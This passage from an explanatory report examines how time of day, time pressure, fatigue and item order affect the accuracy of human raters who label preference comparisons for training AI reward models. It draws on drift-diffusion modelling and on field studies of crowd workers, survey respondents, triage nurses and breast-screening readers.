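Research on other abilities is inconclusive. *Chronotype, Time of Day, and Performance on Intelligence Tests* (2023) reports laboratory work suggesting that people reason through new problems better at their preferred time of day but do not recall knowledge better. It also describes the evidence linking sleepiness to performance on complex tasks as limited. Honesty may also vary with time of day. The Association for Psychological Science's *Virtuous Rhythms* describes an experiment in which early risers cheated more in the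 evening than in the morning. This could matter in preference rating, where raters can easily submit a choice without reading.

### Why labels sorted by clock time can mislead

An AI developer could look for these effects by grouping labels by the rater's local hour and checking each group's accuracy on gold items, which are comparisons with known correct answers. No published study appears to have done this for preference labels. Even if labels made at night were less accurate, the time of day might not be the cause.

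The raters who work at night may differ from those who work by day. Suppose that experienced raters are right on 82% of gold items and newcomers on 70%, at every hour. If experienced raters supply 80% of the labels by day but only 40% at night, overall accuracy drops from about 80% to 75% without anyone performing worse. *A Study of daily sample composition on Amazon Mechanical Turk* found no significant demographic differences between samples recruited at different posting times. This is only mildly reassuring, because two groups of the same average age can differ greatly in experience, and a worker may pick up a task hours after it appears.

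Selection can also hide a real effect. In the second study by Dickinson and colleagues, about a third of the people assigned to the night slot completed the task on time, compared with about 60% in the afternoon slot. If the people who struggle most at night stay away, the remaining labels make night work look safer than it would be for raters who have no choice.

The tasks may also differ by time of day. A batch a developer releases at 09:00 on a winter morning in San Francisco reaches a rater in India at 22:30. If new batches contain harder prompts, her evening accuracy will fall for reasons unrelated to sleep. Late in the day, the queue may also hold more comparisons that other raters have skipped.

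Comparing each rater with herself on randomly assigned prompts would solve much of this, but it would not separate the effects of the body clock from those of hours awake. On an ordinary schedule the two change together, and time on task often rises with them. For example, at 02:00 a rater who woke at 07:00 may have been awake for 19 hours and working for four, while a colleague who woke at 20:00 and has just logged on has been awake for six. Their labels carry the same timestamp, so the developer would also need to know when each rater woke up and started work.

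## Time pressure and the exchange of accuracy for speed

Even a rested, attentive rater can choose badly if she has too little time. People who answer faster on the same task usually make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, dates the first demonstration for choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by speed and found an orderly relation between speed and accuracy. Psychologists have since described the tradeoff with a mathematical model that yields the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model. The model can therefore suggest how haste affects preference labels, although most of the experiments behind it used choices that take about a second.

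### How the drift-diffusion model works

In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options collects noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary. A rater comparing responses A and B keeps a running tally that starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. On average the tally drifts at a rate v, the difference in value between the two responses, which is positive when A is better. Her impressions also fluctuate from moment to moment, so the tally wobbles as it drifts. She chooses A when it reaches +b and B when it reaches −b. Her decision boundary is b, and a higher boundary means a more cautious rater.

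*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the formulas for a simple version, in which the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time:

P(A chosen) = σ(2bv)

Mean decision time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and tanh(bv) rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows. When one response is much better, tanh(bv) is close to 1, and the mean time is about b/v, the time the tally takes to cover the distance b at speed v. When the responses are equally good, only noise moves the tally, and the mean time is b².

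Suppose A is moderately better, with v = 0.5. The rater's accuracy and speed then depend on her boundary:

| Boundary b | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.43 |
| 4 | 98% | 7.71 |

Lowering the boundary from 2 to 1 cuts decision time by 70% and lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. Raising it from 3 to 4 adds only three points of accuracy and takes another 2.3 units of time (the units are arbitrary), so even a conscientious rater has reason to stop before she is certain. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a person learning about two options while every moment of waiting carries a penalty. A timer raises that penalty, which makes it reasonable to stop earlier.

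The loss of accuracy depends on how difficult the comparison is. If A is clearly better (v = 1.5), lowering the boundary from 2 to 1 reduces accuracy from nearly 100% to 95%. If the two responses are almost equal (v = 0.1), accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. Haste therefore reduces accuracy most on moderately difficult comparisons, where a careful rater would usually find the better response but needs time.

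### From the decision boundary to the scale parameter

The Bradley–Terry model can include a scale parameter, a number that multiplies the difference between two values. The lower it is, the more random the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(scale × difference in value)

In the drift-diffusion model, a rater chooses A with probability σ(2bv), where v is the difference in value and b is the rater's boundary, so the scale parameter is 2b. A rater who halves her boundary also halves the scale. Echenique and colleagues apply the model to people labelling the outputs of language models, and point out that giving all labellers the same boundary gives them all the same scale.

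A reward model trained in the usual way has no separate record of the boundary. It would learn a score gap of 2 from many careful labels of the moderately different pair, but a gap of 1 from many hurried labels, as if the responses were closer in quality. Response A still scores higher, so a lower boundary on its own adds only random error.

Lapses also add random error, but they cause more mistakes on easy pairs than a lowered boundary does. For lapses alone to lower accuracy on the moderate pair from 88% to 73%, a rater with a boundary of 2 would have to guess on 39% of comparisons. She would then be right only 80% of the time even when A was clearly better. A rater who had lowered her boundary to 1 would be right on 95% of those easy comparisons. Mistakes on easy pairs therefore suggest inattention more than a modest drop in caution.

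### What hurried people do in the laboratory

The standard experiment tells people to work quickly in some blocks of trials and accurately in others. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, had 14 students judge whether a set of dots was moving left or right. Some dots moved together and the rest moved at random. Under instructions to be fast, the students' median response times were 120 to 200 milliseconds shorter, while their accuracy was between 0 and 6 percentage points lower, depending on difficulty. The model fitted both conditions well when only the boundary changed. The distance between the two boundaries was 0.152 under accuracy instructions and 0.109 under speed instructions, a reduction of 28%. (These figures use a different scale for the noise from the example above.)

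Many preference comparisons depend on what the rater values, whereas judging dots has a correct answer. In *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010) tested the model on choices between snack foods. Eight students first rated how much they would like to eat each food. They then made 750 choices under instructions to choose only when sure and 750 under instructions to choose as quickly as possible. Each pair of pictures appeared for a fiftieth of a second, and the students chose by moving their eyes left or right. They knew they would have to eat one of the foods they chose.

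Without time pressure, the students took 574 milliseconds on average and picked the food they had rated higher 83.2% of the time. Under pressure, they took 426 milliseconds and picked it 75.7% of the time. With only eight students, the drop in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.09), and two of them became more accurate when hurried. The estimated boundary fell for all eight, from a reported average of 0.102 to 0.060. The drift also seemed to become noisier from one choice to the next, though the evidence for this was no stronger than for the drop in accuracy. Milosavljevic and colleagues suggest that people with less time may also measure the values less precisely. If so, hurried raters would collect less evidence and worse evidence, and the change in the boundary alone would understate the harm.

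Psychologists have also asked whether hurried people gather less evidence on every trial or guess on some trials and take full care on the rest. Heitz describes a 1971 experiment on telling colours apart that fitted the guessing explanation well, but the task may have been so easy that guessing was the only way to beat the deadline. In 1972 Swensson asked people which of two rectangles was longer. After he removed the trials that looked like guesses, accuracy on the harder version still varied with response time. A year later Reed prevented early guesses by letting people respond only on a signal, and accuracy again depended on how long they had. Guessing happens, especially under very short deadlines, but it can't explain the whole tradeoff.

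When people work under the same instructions at the same difficulty, their slower answers tend to be less accurate. Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019) confirmed this with moving dots in *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*. The simple model above predicts no such difference. Ratcliff and McKoon explain it by letting the quality of the evidence vary from trial to trial, so that weak evidence produces answers that are slow and often wrong. When instructions stress speed, however, errors are usually faster than correct answers. A vendor that deleted the quickest labels would therefore remove many mistakes from a rushed session but could remove some of the most accurate judgments from a careful one.

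### When one response has a head start

So far the tally has started at zero. If a rater glances at the two responses and expects the longer one to win, it may start closer to that response's boundary. Suppose the longer response gets a head start of h and the two are equally good. The longer one then wins with probability

(b + h) / (2b)

With a head start of h = 0.25, the longer of two equally good responses wins 56% of the time when the decision boundary b is 2 and 62.5% of the time when b is 1. The head start covers an eighth of the distance to the boundary in the first case and a quarter in the second, and the hurried rater collects less evidence that could offset it. Lowering b from 2 to 1 raises the advantage of length from 0.25 to 0.51 in Bradley–Terry scores and halves the score gap that comes from real quality.

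When one response is better, its chance of winning is

(1 − e^(−2v(b + h))) / (1 − e^(−4bv))

where h is negative if the head start belongs to the other response. For v = 0.5, the results are as follows:

| | b = 2 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Better response is also longer | 91% | 83% |
| Better response is shorter | 84% | 61% |

Length changes the better response's chance of winning by 7 points at the higher boundary and by more than 21 at the lower one, so haste roughly triples the directional error.

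This result depends on where the bias towards longer responses enters the decision. Some raters may think longer responses are better, and then length adds to the drift. A drift of 0.063 towards the longer response also makes it win 56% of the time at b = 2, but only 53% at b = 1. If a rater instead reduces the head start in proportion to the boundary, the longer response wins 56% of the time at either speed. We therefore can't conclude from the model alone that time pressure increases the bias.

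Experiments suggest that expectations often give the likelier answer a head start. Ratcliff and McKoon told 17 students before each block that 75% of the displays would move in one direction. The students' starting point shifted towards the likelier answer, to about a third of the way from that answer's boundary to the other, while the drift changed only modestly. A rater who has learned that longer responses usually win might similarly start each comparison leaning towards the longer one.

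Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, tested how people with such leans choose when hurried. Their 102 participants made 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger, such as whether to keep 95 units and give 18 or keep 85 and give 21. In some rounds they had to choose within two seconds, and in others they had to look at the options for ten seconds first. Under time pressure, selfish people became more selfish and generous people became more generous. If time pressure only lowered the boundary, everyone's choices should have moved towards an even split between selfish and generous. Simulations reproduced the observed pattern when each simulated person had a fixed head start of 0.25, but not when all of them started in the middle. The starting points estimated from people's untimed choices also matched the direction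 in which their choices shifted under time pressure.

A rival explanation, given in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, is that time pressure affects choices by changing what people attend to. The paper compared similar choices that took 0.86 seconds under high pressure and 3.71 seconds under low pressure. In the first study, the share of generous choices fell from 41% to 37%, but neither of two replications found the drop. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, describes a related result in which hurried people became less biased towards immediate payments, apparently because they focused on the amounts and neglected the dates. The reviewers warn against drawing conclusions about intuition without checking how time pressure changes the search for information.

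The two explanations have different consequences for a rater. If she starts out leaning toward one response, enough good evidence can overcome that preference. If she never reads the part of a response that contains the error, a more cautious decision boundary will help only if it also makes her read further. Experiments with text would have to establish which features of a response gain weight under time pressure.

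### Deadlines, targets, pay and practice

A rater can speed up for several reasons, which may affect her labels differently. A hard deadline ends the task whether or not she has decided. Heitz notes that deadlines encourage guessing when they are too short and have little effect when they are too long. The risk of running out of time is greatest when two responses are close in quality. At b = 2, a near tie (v = 0.1) takes 3.95 units of time on average, compared with 1.33 for a clear difference (v = 1.5). On the Outlier projects where a task expired without pay, a rater who was still undecided near the end had a strong reason to choose whichever response seemed better so far.

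Milosavljevic and colleagues tested a version of the model in which people gradually lower their boundary, as one might expect them to do when a deadline approaches. It did not improve on their best version with fixed boundaries. However, their participants were told to hurry but had no deadline, so the result may not hold for a rater who can see a countdown.

A target for average time, like those in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, gives a rater more freedom. She can spend less time on clear differences and more on close ones while still meeting the target. But if most comparisons need more time than the target allows, she has to lower her boundary or read less on many of them, including those she would have judged well with a little longer. Verbal instructions to hurry have a weaker effect because, according to Heitz, people told to change their speed tend to drift back towards their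 natural pace.

Pay can change how fast people work even without a time limit. In a 1966 experiment that Heitz describes, Fitts gave participants points according to both speed and accuracy. A fast correct answer always earned one point. In the speed condition, participants lost half a point for a slow correct answer and only a tenth for a fast wrong one. The accuracy condition swapped those two penalties. People adjusted their speed and accuracy to the rewards even without being told to. Pay per task creates a similar incentive for raters if the vendor rarely checks the labels, because a slow correct judgment lowers their hourly earnings more than a fast wrong one.

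In the model, the strength of that incentive depends on how much time each comparison takes besides the decision, for reading and for loading the next task. If a vendor pays only for correct choices, v = 0.5 and this other time is one unit, a rater makes 0.38 correct choices per unit of time at b = 1 and 0.22 at b = 2, so she earns more by deciding quickly. With 20 units of other time, the rates are 0.035 at b = 1 and 0.038 at b = 2, so she earns slightly more by taking longer, because a few extra seconds of thought add little to a task that already involves minutes of reading. If the vendor pays for every choice, right or wrong, the most profitable boundary is zero in both cases, and only the risk of a check or the rater's own standards keep her from guessing.

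People respond to the pace of a task roughly as this calculation predicts. Heitz cites experiments in which participants decided faster and less accurately when the next trial came sooner, but even those who were sensitive to the pace could need about 20 trials to adjust, and some did not change at all. The calculation leaves out the easiest way for a rater to save time, which is to read less.

Practice also makes people faster, partly by making them better at the task. In *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed*, Reinhartz, Strobach and colleagues (2023) analysed 20 training sessions that 30 young adults completed at home over four weeks. In each session, participants decided 1,500 times whether two faces, numbers or patterns matched. Their drift rate rose during training, which means they gathered evidence more efficiently. The boundary also fell, mostly in the early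 sessions, as did the time spent on processes other than the decision. Their error rate rose somewhat, even though they were told after every trial whether they had been right. In several earlier experiments, people became both faster and more accurate.

Raters who lower their boundary with practice may be correcting excess caution. According to *Stability and Change in Diffusion Model Parameters over Two Years*, people often start a new task too cautiously and later settle closer to the boundary that serves them best. They seem to keep the lower boundary when they return to the task months later. An experienced rater's speed should therefore be interpreted differently from a hurried newcomer's. If practice raises v from 0.5 to 0.75 while b falls from 2 to 1.5, the rater's mean decision time drops from 3.05 to 1.62 and her accuracy rises slightly, from 88% to 90%. A newcomer who matched that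 speed by lowering her boundary alone would have much the same timing record but be right about 80% of the time.

### From seconds to minutes

Comparing two long responses is a very different task from judging dots. Ratcliff and McKoon say that researchers should apply the diffusion model only to single-stage decisions with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, say it may work for somewhat slower choices, but suggest that much longer ones probably involve several attempts at a decision. The standard version also assumes that evidence arrives at a constant rate, which Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, say holds for the second or two that a decision takes.

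*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that people took an average of 419 seconds, excluding outliers, to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult prompt. Asking them to also mark the passages they liked and disliked raised the average only to 455 seconds. The small difference suggests that most of the work is reading the responses and forming a view of them, which both tasks require.

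Raters gather evidence at an uneven rate as they read. In the ibuprofen example, the long response B looks better until the rater reaches the mistake halfway down, so the drift favours B at first and then turns sharply towards A. A rater with a low boundary may choose B before she reaches the mistake. Haste then produces a consistent error, where the standard model would predict only a noisier choice. The simple formulas can't describe this because they use a single value of v for the whole comparison.

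Total time can also hide a large cut in deliberation. Suppose a rater reads 250 words a minute and compares two responses that total 1,000 words. Reading takes her four minutes, and a careful decision takes another minute. If the model's proportions held at this timescale, lowering her boundary from 2 to 1 would shorten the decision from 60 seconds to about 18 and reduce her accuracy on a moderate difference from 88% to 73%, but the whole task would be only 14% shorter. A rater who skimmed both responses and then thought for a long time could also have the same total time as one who read them closely and chose at once.

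Total rating times can be hard to interpret. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), each participant compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. Participants' median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers found that pace stayed consistent through the task and saw no sign of rushing. But at 108 seconds a pair, the fastest participant would have had to read more than 500 words a minute to finish both stories, with no time left for the ratings. A steady pace is good evidence that participants did not speed up during the task, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that they read both stories in full.

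No published experiment appears to have varied the time limit on comparisons of language model outputs. In both studies above, the researchers recorded how long people took but did not randomly assign them different time limits. Research that uses response times in preference learning has not tested this either. Echenique and colleagues tested their method for estimating preferences on simulated data and on choices between sooner and later payments, and they note that standard preference datasets do not record response times. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used simulated response times and caution that real ones also depend on the annotator's usual speed and the complexity of the task.

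In the closest experiment on judging text, reported in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, with various time limits or none. Overall, workers with time limits agreed more with editors' judgments than workers with unlimited time, and agreement was highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document. A limit may have kept workers from getting distracted, which would fit the opportunity-cost account of attention.

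That finding is a serious objection to the claim that time limits always make labels worse, but it does not show that a 30-second limit would be safe for preference rating. A worker can often tell what a document is about without reading all of it, whereas finding one wrong sentence in a fluent answer usually requires reading up to that sentence. A limit that leaves enough time to read both responses might therefore improve the labels by discouraging distraction, while a slightly shorter one could make raters miss the errors that should decide the comparison.

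## What long runs of real judgments show

Laboratory tasks can show how tiredness and haste affect a judgment, but they are a poor guide to how much judgments change over a working day. Studies of people making long runs of real judgments provide better evidence. The people in these studies labelled tweets and images, answered surveys, assessed callers to a health service or read breast scans, but none compared chatbot responses. Their answers often shifted slightly during a session, but their accuracy, where researchers could measure it, usually changed very little. The largest declines come from studies in which the order of the cases could have produced the decline.

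### Fifty tweets in a row

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels from 908 US crowd workers, who each judged whether up to 50 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Workers were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. The researchers had shuffled the tweets, so differences in content should not account for the drop.

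Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause, partly because the decline did not clearly depend on how they laid out the questions. The tweets had no agreed correct labels, so the later labels were not necessarily worse. The workers may have begun to need more evidence before applying a label, like the observers in vigilance experiments whose response criterion became stricter.

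The main weakness is that all 15 workers who judged a given batch of 50 tweets saw them in the same order. Each tweet therefore had only one position, and the same pattern would appear if milder tweets happened to fall later. The published standard errors are the size expected from 44,550 independent labels, but there were only 3,000 tweets. If the share of workers who call a tweet offensive or hateful varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard errors should be more than twice as large. The decline for offensive language would still be 2.4 standard errors from zero, but the decline for hate speech would be only 1.5, which could easily be chance.

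The same data allow a second comparison that avoids this problem. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) collected the labels for *Annotation Sensitivity* and randomly assigned the workers to five versions of the task. In one version, workers judged all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language. In another, they judged offensive language first. Workers called 59.0% of the tweets offensive when that was their first pass and 54.4% when it was their second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%.

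Both groups judged the same tweets, so milder tweets cannot explain these differences, but having already answered a different question about each tweet might. In two other versions, workers answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next, so neither question came much later in the session than the other. They called 29.6% of tweets hateful when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second, nearly the same drop as between the two passes. The share they called offensive hardly changed, at 58.5% and 58.8%. The evidence that earlier work made people more reluctant to apply a label is therefore fairly good for offensive language but weak for hate speech.

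Kern and colleagues also trained models on the labels. The models predicted second-pass labels for offensive language less accurately than first-pass labels, a difference the researchers tentatively attribute to fatigue. They found no similar difference for hate speech.

### Carry-over from one item to the next

A worker's answer can also depend on the item just before it. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether workers' answers predicted their next answers after allowing for the expert label. In a task about which of two events happened first, the odds that reasonably accurate workers gave a particular answer were about 43% lower if they had given it on the previous item. Perhaps these workers expected the correct answer to alternate more often than it did.

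Workers who scored translations on a 100-point scale showed the opposite effect, with scores moving towards the previous score. For workers who passed the quality checks comfortably, the coefficient for this carry-over fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set of 100 translations to 0.015 in the last, probably because they were learning to use the scale. Among workers whose scores the researchers rejected as poor, it was 0.179 in the first third and 0.225 in the last, so a session of this length seems to have helped only the workers who were trying.

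Collecting more labels reduced the bias but did not remove it. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order so that the errors cancel out.

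Comparing two responses side by side should remove some of this carry-over, since a terrible previous pair makes both look better. A rater who has chosen the left-hand response three times in a row may still feel that the right-hand one is due. If software randomizes which response goes on the left, that habit adds only random error to the preference labels.

### Nine million labels with steady accuracy

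The main evidence against a decline comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), which analysed about nine million labels that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers produced for images over several months. Some workers described parts of an image, some wrote questions and answers about it, and others checked those questions and answers.

Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, the accuracy of descriptions fell from 97.9% at the start of their time on the project to 96.6% at the end, and the accuracy of questions and answers fell from 88.4% to 87.5%. Checkers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, and they became about 25% faster. Workers differed from one another much more than they changed over time. A worker's average on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end to within 3.4 points on average.

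Hata and colleagues conclude that these workers did not suffer from long-term fatigue. Accuracy could still have fallen within each session, because the researchers measured time as a percentage of each worker's whole career on the task. If a worker were right 90% of the time in the first hour of each working day and 80% in the last, every tenth of her career would contain the same mix of first and last hours, so her accuracy would look flat.

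The workers also had far more control than many preference raters. They had two and a half hours for a task that took about four minutes, or one hour for a task that took three. They could stop whenever they liked, so those who tired or did badly could leave. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who wrote descriptions reached 100 tasks, and only 177 of the 3,913 checkers did.

Hata and colleagues showed how strong this selection can be in an experiment in which 1,134 new workers checked descriptions of images. Some workers had to get 96% of the hidden test questions right to guarantee that their work would be accepted, while others needed only 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, whether or not workers could see their scores. But of the 267 workers who faced the higher standard and could see their scores, 200 quit after falling below it. The workers who stayed did not try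 harder to meet the standard. A rater who needs the income may feel less free to leave.

Workers can also put in less effort without becoming less accurate. About 7% of the workers who wrote descriptions were satisficing, or doing just enough to get by. They had begun to write sentences that were correct but so general that they suited almost any image. Beck (2025) notes in *Improving Annotation Quality* that researchers have barely studied two similar habits in labelling: working implausibly fast and giving every item the same label. A preference rater could likewise keep getting easy gold items right while putting less thought into close comparisons.

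Three studies cited in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) found that labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. In their own analysis of tweets labelled by 44 students, Räbiger and colleagues left out the later labels of the students who labelled the most, to avoid the effects of fatigue. Their data therefore cannot show when practice stops helping and fatigue begins to matter.

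### Repeated choices in surveys

Economists and transport researchers run stated-choice surveys, which have the same form as preference rating. People choose repeatedly between options, such as a slow, cheap journey and a fast, expensive one. Researchers infer from these choices how much people value time and money, using a formula closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. If people tire, their choices should become more random, and the scale parameter should fall as the survey goes on.

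In 1994 Bradley and Daly found such a fall in a survey with up to 16 choices, and other researchers often cited it as a reason to keep surveys short. Daly later re-examined the finding with Hess and Hensher in *Not bored yet* (2012), which analysed surveys from several countries in which people made between 8 and 16 choices. Each respondent saw the questions in a separate random order, which avoids the weakness in the tweet study. The researchers let the scale parameter vary by position and found no general decline in any of the surveys. In some samples it rose, which suggests people were learning.

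A drop in the scale parameter can be mistaken for fatigue, as one Danish survey shows. Among people who were not commuting, the scale dropped sharply after the first question because so many of them had picked the left-hand option in that question that their choices were unusually easy to predict. Travel time had no significant effect on that first choice. Respondents relied less on position as they settled in. Predictable choices are therefore not always thoughtful, and the first few comparisons in a session may deserve as much suspicion as the last.

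Other surveys have given mixed results. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked people to choose between high-speed internet services. People who answered by post stayed consistent throughout, but online respondents' answers got worse. It may have helped that a paper form is easy to put down and return to, although the two samples could also have differed in other ways. Hess and colleagues describe several surveys in which choices became more consistent at first and less consistent later. In one survey with 96 questions, the scale rose and then fell.

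People's priorities can also shift while their consistency stays the same. In several of the surveys that Hess and colleagues analysed, respondents gave more weight to cost as they went on. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2012), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, warn that learning and fatigue may change both people's tastes and the randomness of their choices. Testing only for extra randomness could therefore miss a shift in priorities.

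Survey choices also require much less reading than comparisons of chatbot responses. The comparisons of long responses mentioned earlier took about seven minutes each, so 16 of them would take nearly two hours. The surveys are good evidence that making 16 choices does not by itself wear people out, but little evidence about the effect of two hours of close reading.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

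Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and leads them to make worse or easier decisions later. Its best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011 Danziger and colleagues reported that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within a session and recovered after a food break. They argued that tired judges fell back on the easy option of keeping the prisoner in jail.

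Their argument depended on cases being heard in an essentially random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to win parole, usually came last before a break. Glöckner later used simulations to show that sensible planning could explain part of the decline. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would end the session with quick refusals. Preference raters could create a similar pattern by leaving the longest prompts until after lunch.

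Studies of doctors have the same problem. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites findings that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on, and more opioids for low-back pain towards the end of the day. Tired doctors may choose the easier option, but patients who come in the evening may also differ from those who come in the morning.

Researchers can check financial forecasts against what happened. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) describes a study of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings. Analysts who had already issued many forecasts that day were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb. However, analysts may start with the companies they know best or care about most, which would make later forecasts worse even without fatigue.

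Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, used a test that largely avoids the problem of case order. They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the new data on 231,076 calls.

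For part of each afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started, and the phone system assigned both groups calls from the same queue. The first group had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the second had worked for about half an hour and taken four. If decision fatigue mattered, the first group should have relied more often on their usual rating for each type of problem and, out of caution, rated calls as more urgent.

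Neither difference was large. If a fresh nurse gives her usual rating in 50% of calls, a nurse near the end of her shift would do so in 48% to 55% of calls (95% interval). Tired nurses rated calls 0.05 standard deviations more urgent, with an interval from just below zero to 0.10. The researchers also compared calls just before a break with calls just after it, and again found no sign of the changes they had predicted.

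Andersson and colleagues report that their data were more than 22 times as probable under no effect of fatigue as under the predicted effect. This ratio overstates the evidence. For urgency, the calculation put more than two-thirds of the predicted effect's weight on differences larger than the five-level scale can show, so almost any realistic effect would look like no effect by comparison. The intervals are a better guide, and they are compatible with a shift of a few percentage points.

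They do count strongly against the large effects in some earlier work. Emil Persson, one of the researchers, had previously estimated with colleagues that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled about 40% of patients for an operation at the start of a half-day shift and 20% at the end. The new study had enough data to detect an effect half that size.

The Swedish data also show that sorting judgments by clock time can be misleading. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00 and 21.1% at around midnight, but people who phone at midnight probably have more urgent problems.

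The study did not measure whether the nurses' ratings were right, so it cannot rule out an increase in random error. Unlike many preference raters, who have only written guidelines, the nurses used software that guided them through the caller's symptoms, which may have protected them from lapses.

### Reading breast scans

Researchers can check accuracy more directly in breast screening, because further tests show whether a woman has cancer. In England, two specialists read each woman's scans and decide whether to recall her for tests. Most women are healthy, and signs of cancer can be hard to see, so the work resembles both a vigilance task and the search for a factual error in a fluent response.

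Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether readers miss more cancers towards the end of a batch of mammograms. Two readers normally go through each batch in the same order, so if they tire, both are most tired when they read the same women's mammograms. The researchers randomly assigned some batches to have one reader work backwards. If attention declined, one reader would then be fresh at each end of the batch, and the pair should find more cancers.

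The trial included 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about 0.04 percentage points. Rates of recall and disagreement were also similar.

Individual readers' recall rates, however, fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over a batch of 40 women, while their cancer detection rates stayed the same. Part of the fall came from differences between the women. Adjusting for age and previous screening reduced the drop in the odds of recall from 17% to 11%.

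A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the readers may not have worked long enough to tire. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore used data from the trial to study runs in which readers assessed up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most readers, that meant over two hours of work. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening, which gave a better measure of what readers had missed.

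Readers' sensitivity to cancer did not measurably change. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Because they found as many cancers with fewer false alarms, their overall accuracy improved. The pattern held in sessions of every length and when readers worked through a batch backwards. Readers partly returned to their earlier habits after a break, and they recalled the most women at the start of the day.

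These experts became stricter during real work, as people do in laboratory vigilance tasks. Whether this does harm depends on how strict a reader is at the start. The English readers began by recalling many women with only slight signs of cancer, so they could become stricter without missing more cancers. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 women, but the number of cancers found also fell, by 5%. That study did not check for missed cancers or for differences between the women. Similarly, a rater who starts by flagging every doubtful sentence may be able to flag fewer without missing many more mistakes, but this is less likely for a rater who starts by flagging only obvious ones.

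The English readers also had several protections. They worked at their own pace, took breaks when they chose, read at least 5,000 cases a year and had their performance audited regularly. The freedom to take breaks may be especially useful. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of airport security in which staff who could screen bags for up to an hour, but stop when they wanted, detected as many fake threats as staff on the usual 20-minute limit.

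### How large a change is plausible

The shifts in how people answer look more similar when expressed as changes in the response criterion, measured in standard deviations. The starting and final shares for tweets are estimates based on the published averages and slopes.

| Judgment | Length of run | Change in share | Approximate shift in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a tweet hateful | 50 tweets | 31% to 29% | 0.08 |
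| Calling a tweet offensive | 50 tweets | 59% to 54% | 0.11 |
| Recalling a healthy woman, Norway | 100 women | 5.3% to 4.3% | 0.10 |
| Recalling a woman, England | 200 women | 4.7% to 3.2% | 0.17 |

A shift of 0.15 would have only a small effect in the earlier ibuprofen example. Raters would notice the mistake 80% of the time instead of 84%, and the correct answer would win 88% of comparisons instead of 90%. The largest average drop in accuracy among Hata and colleagues' workers was similar, at 1.3 points.

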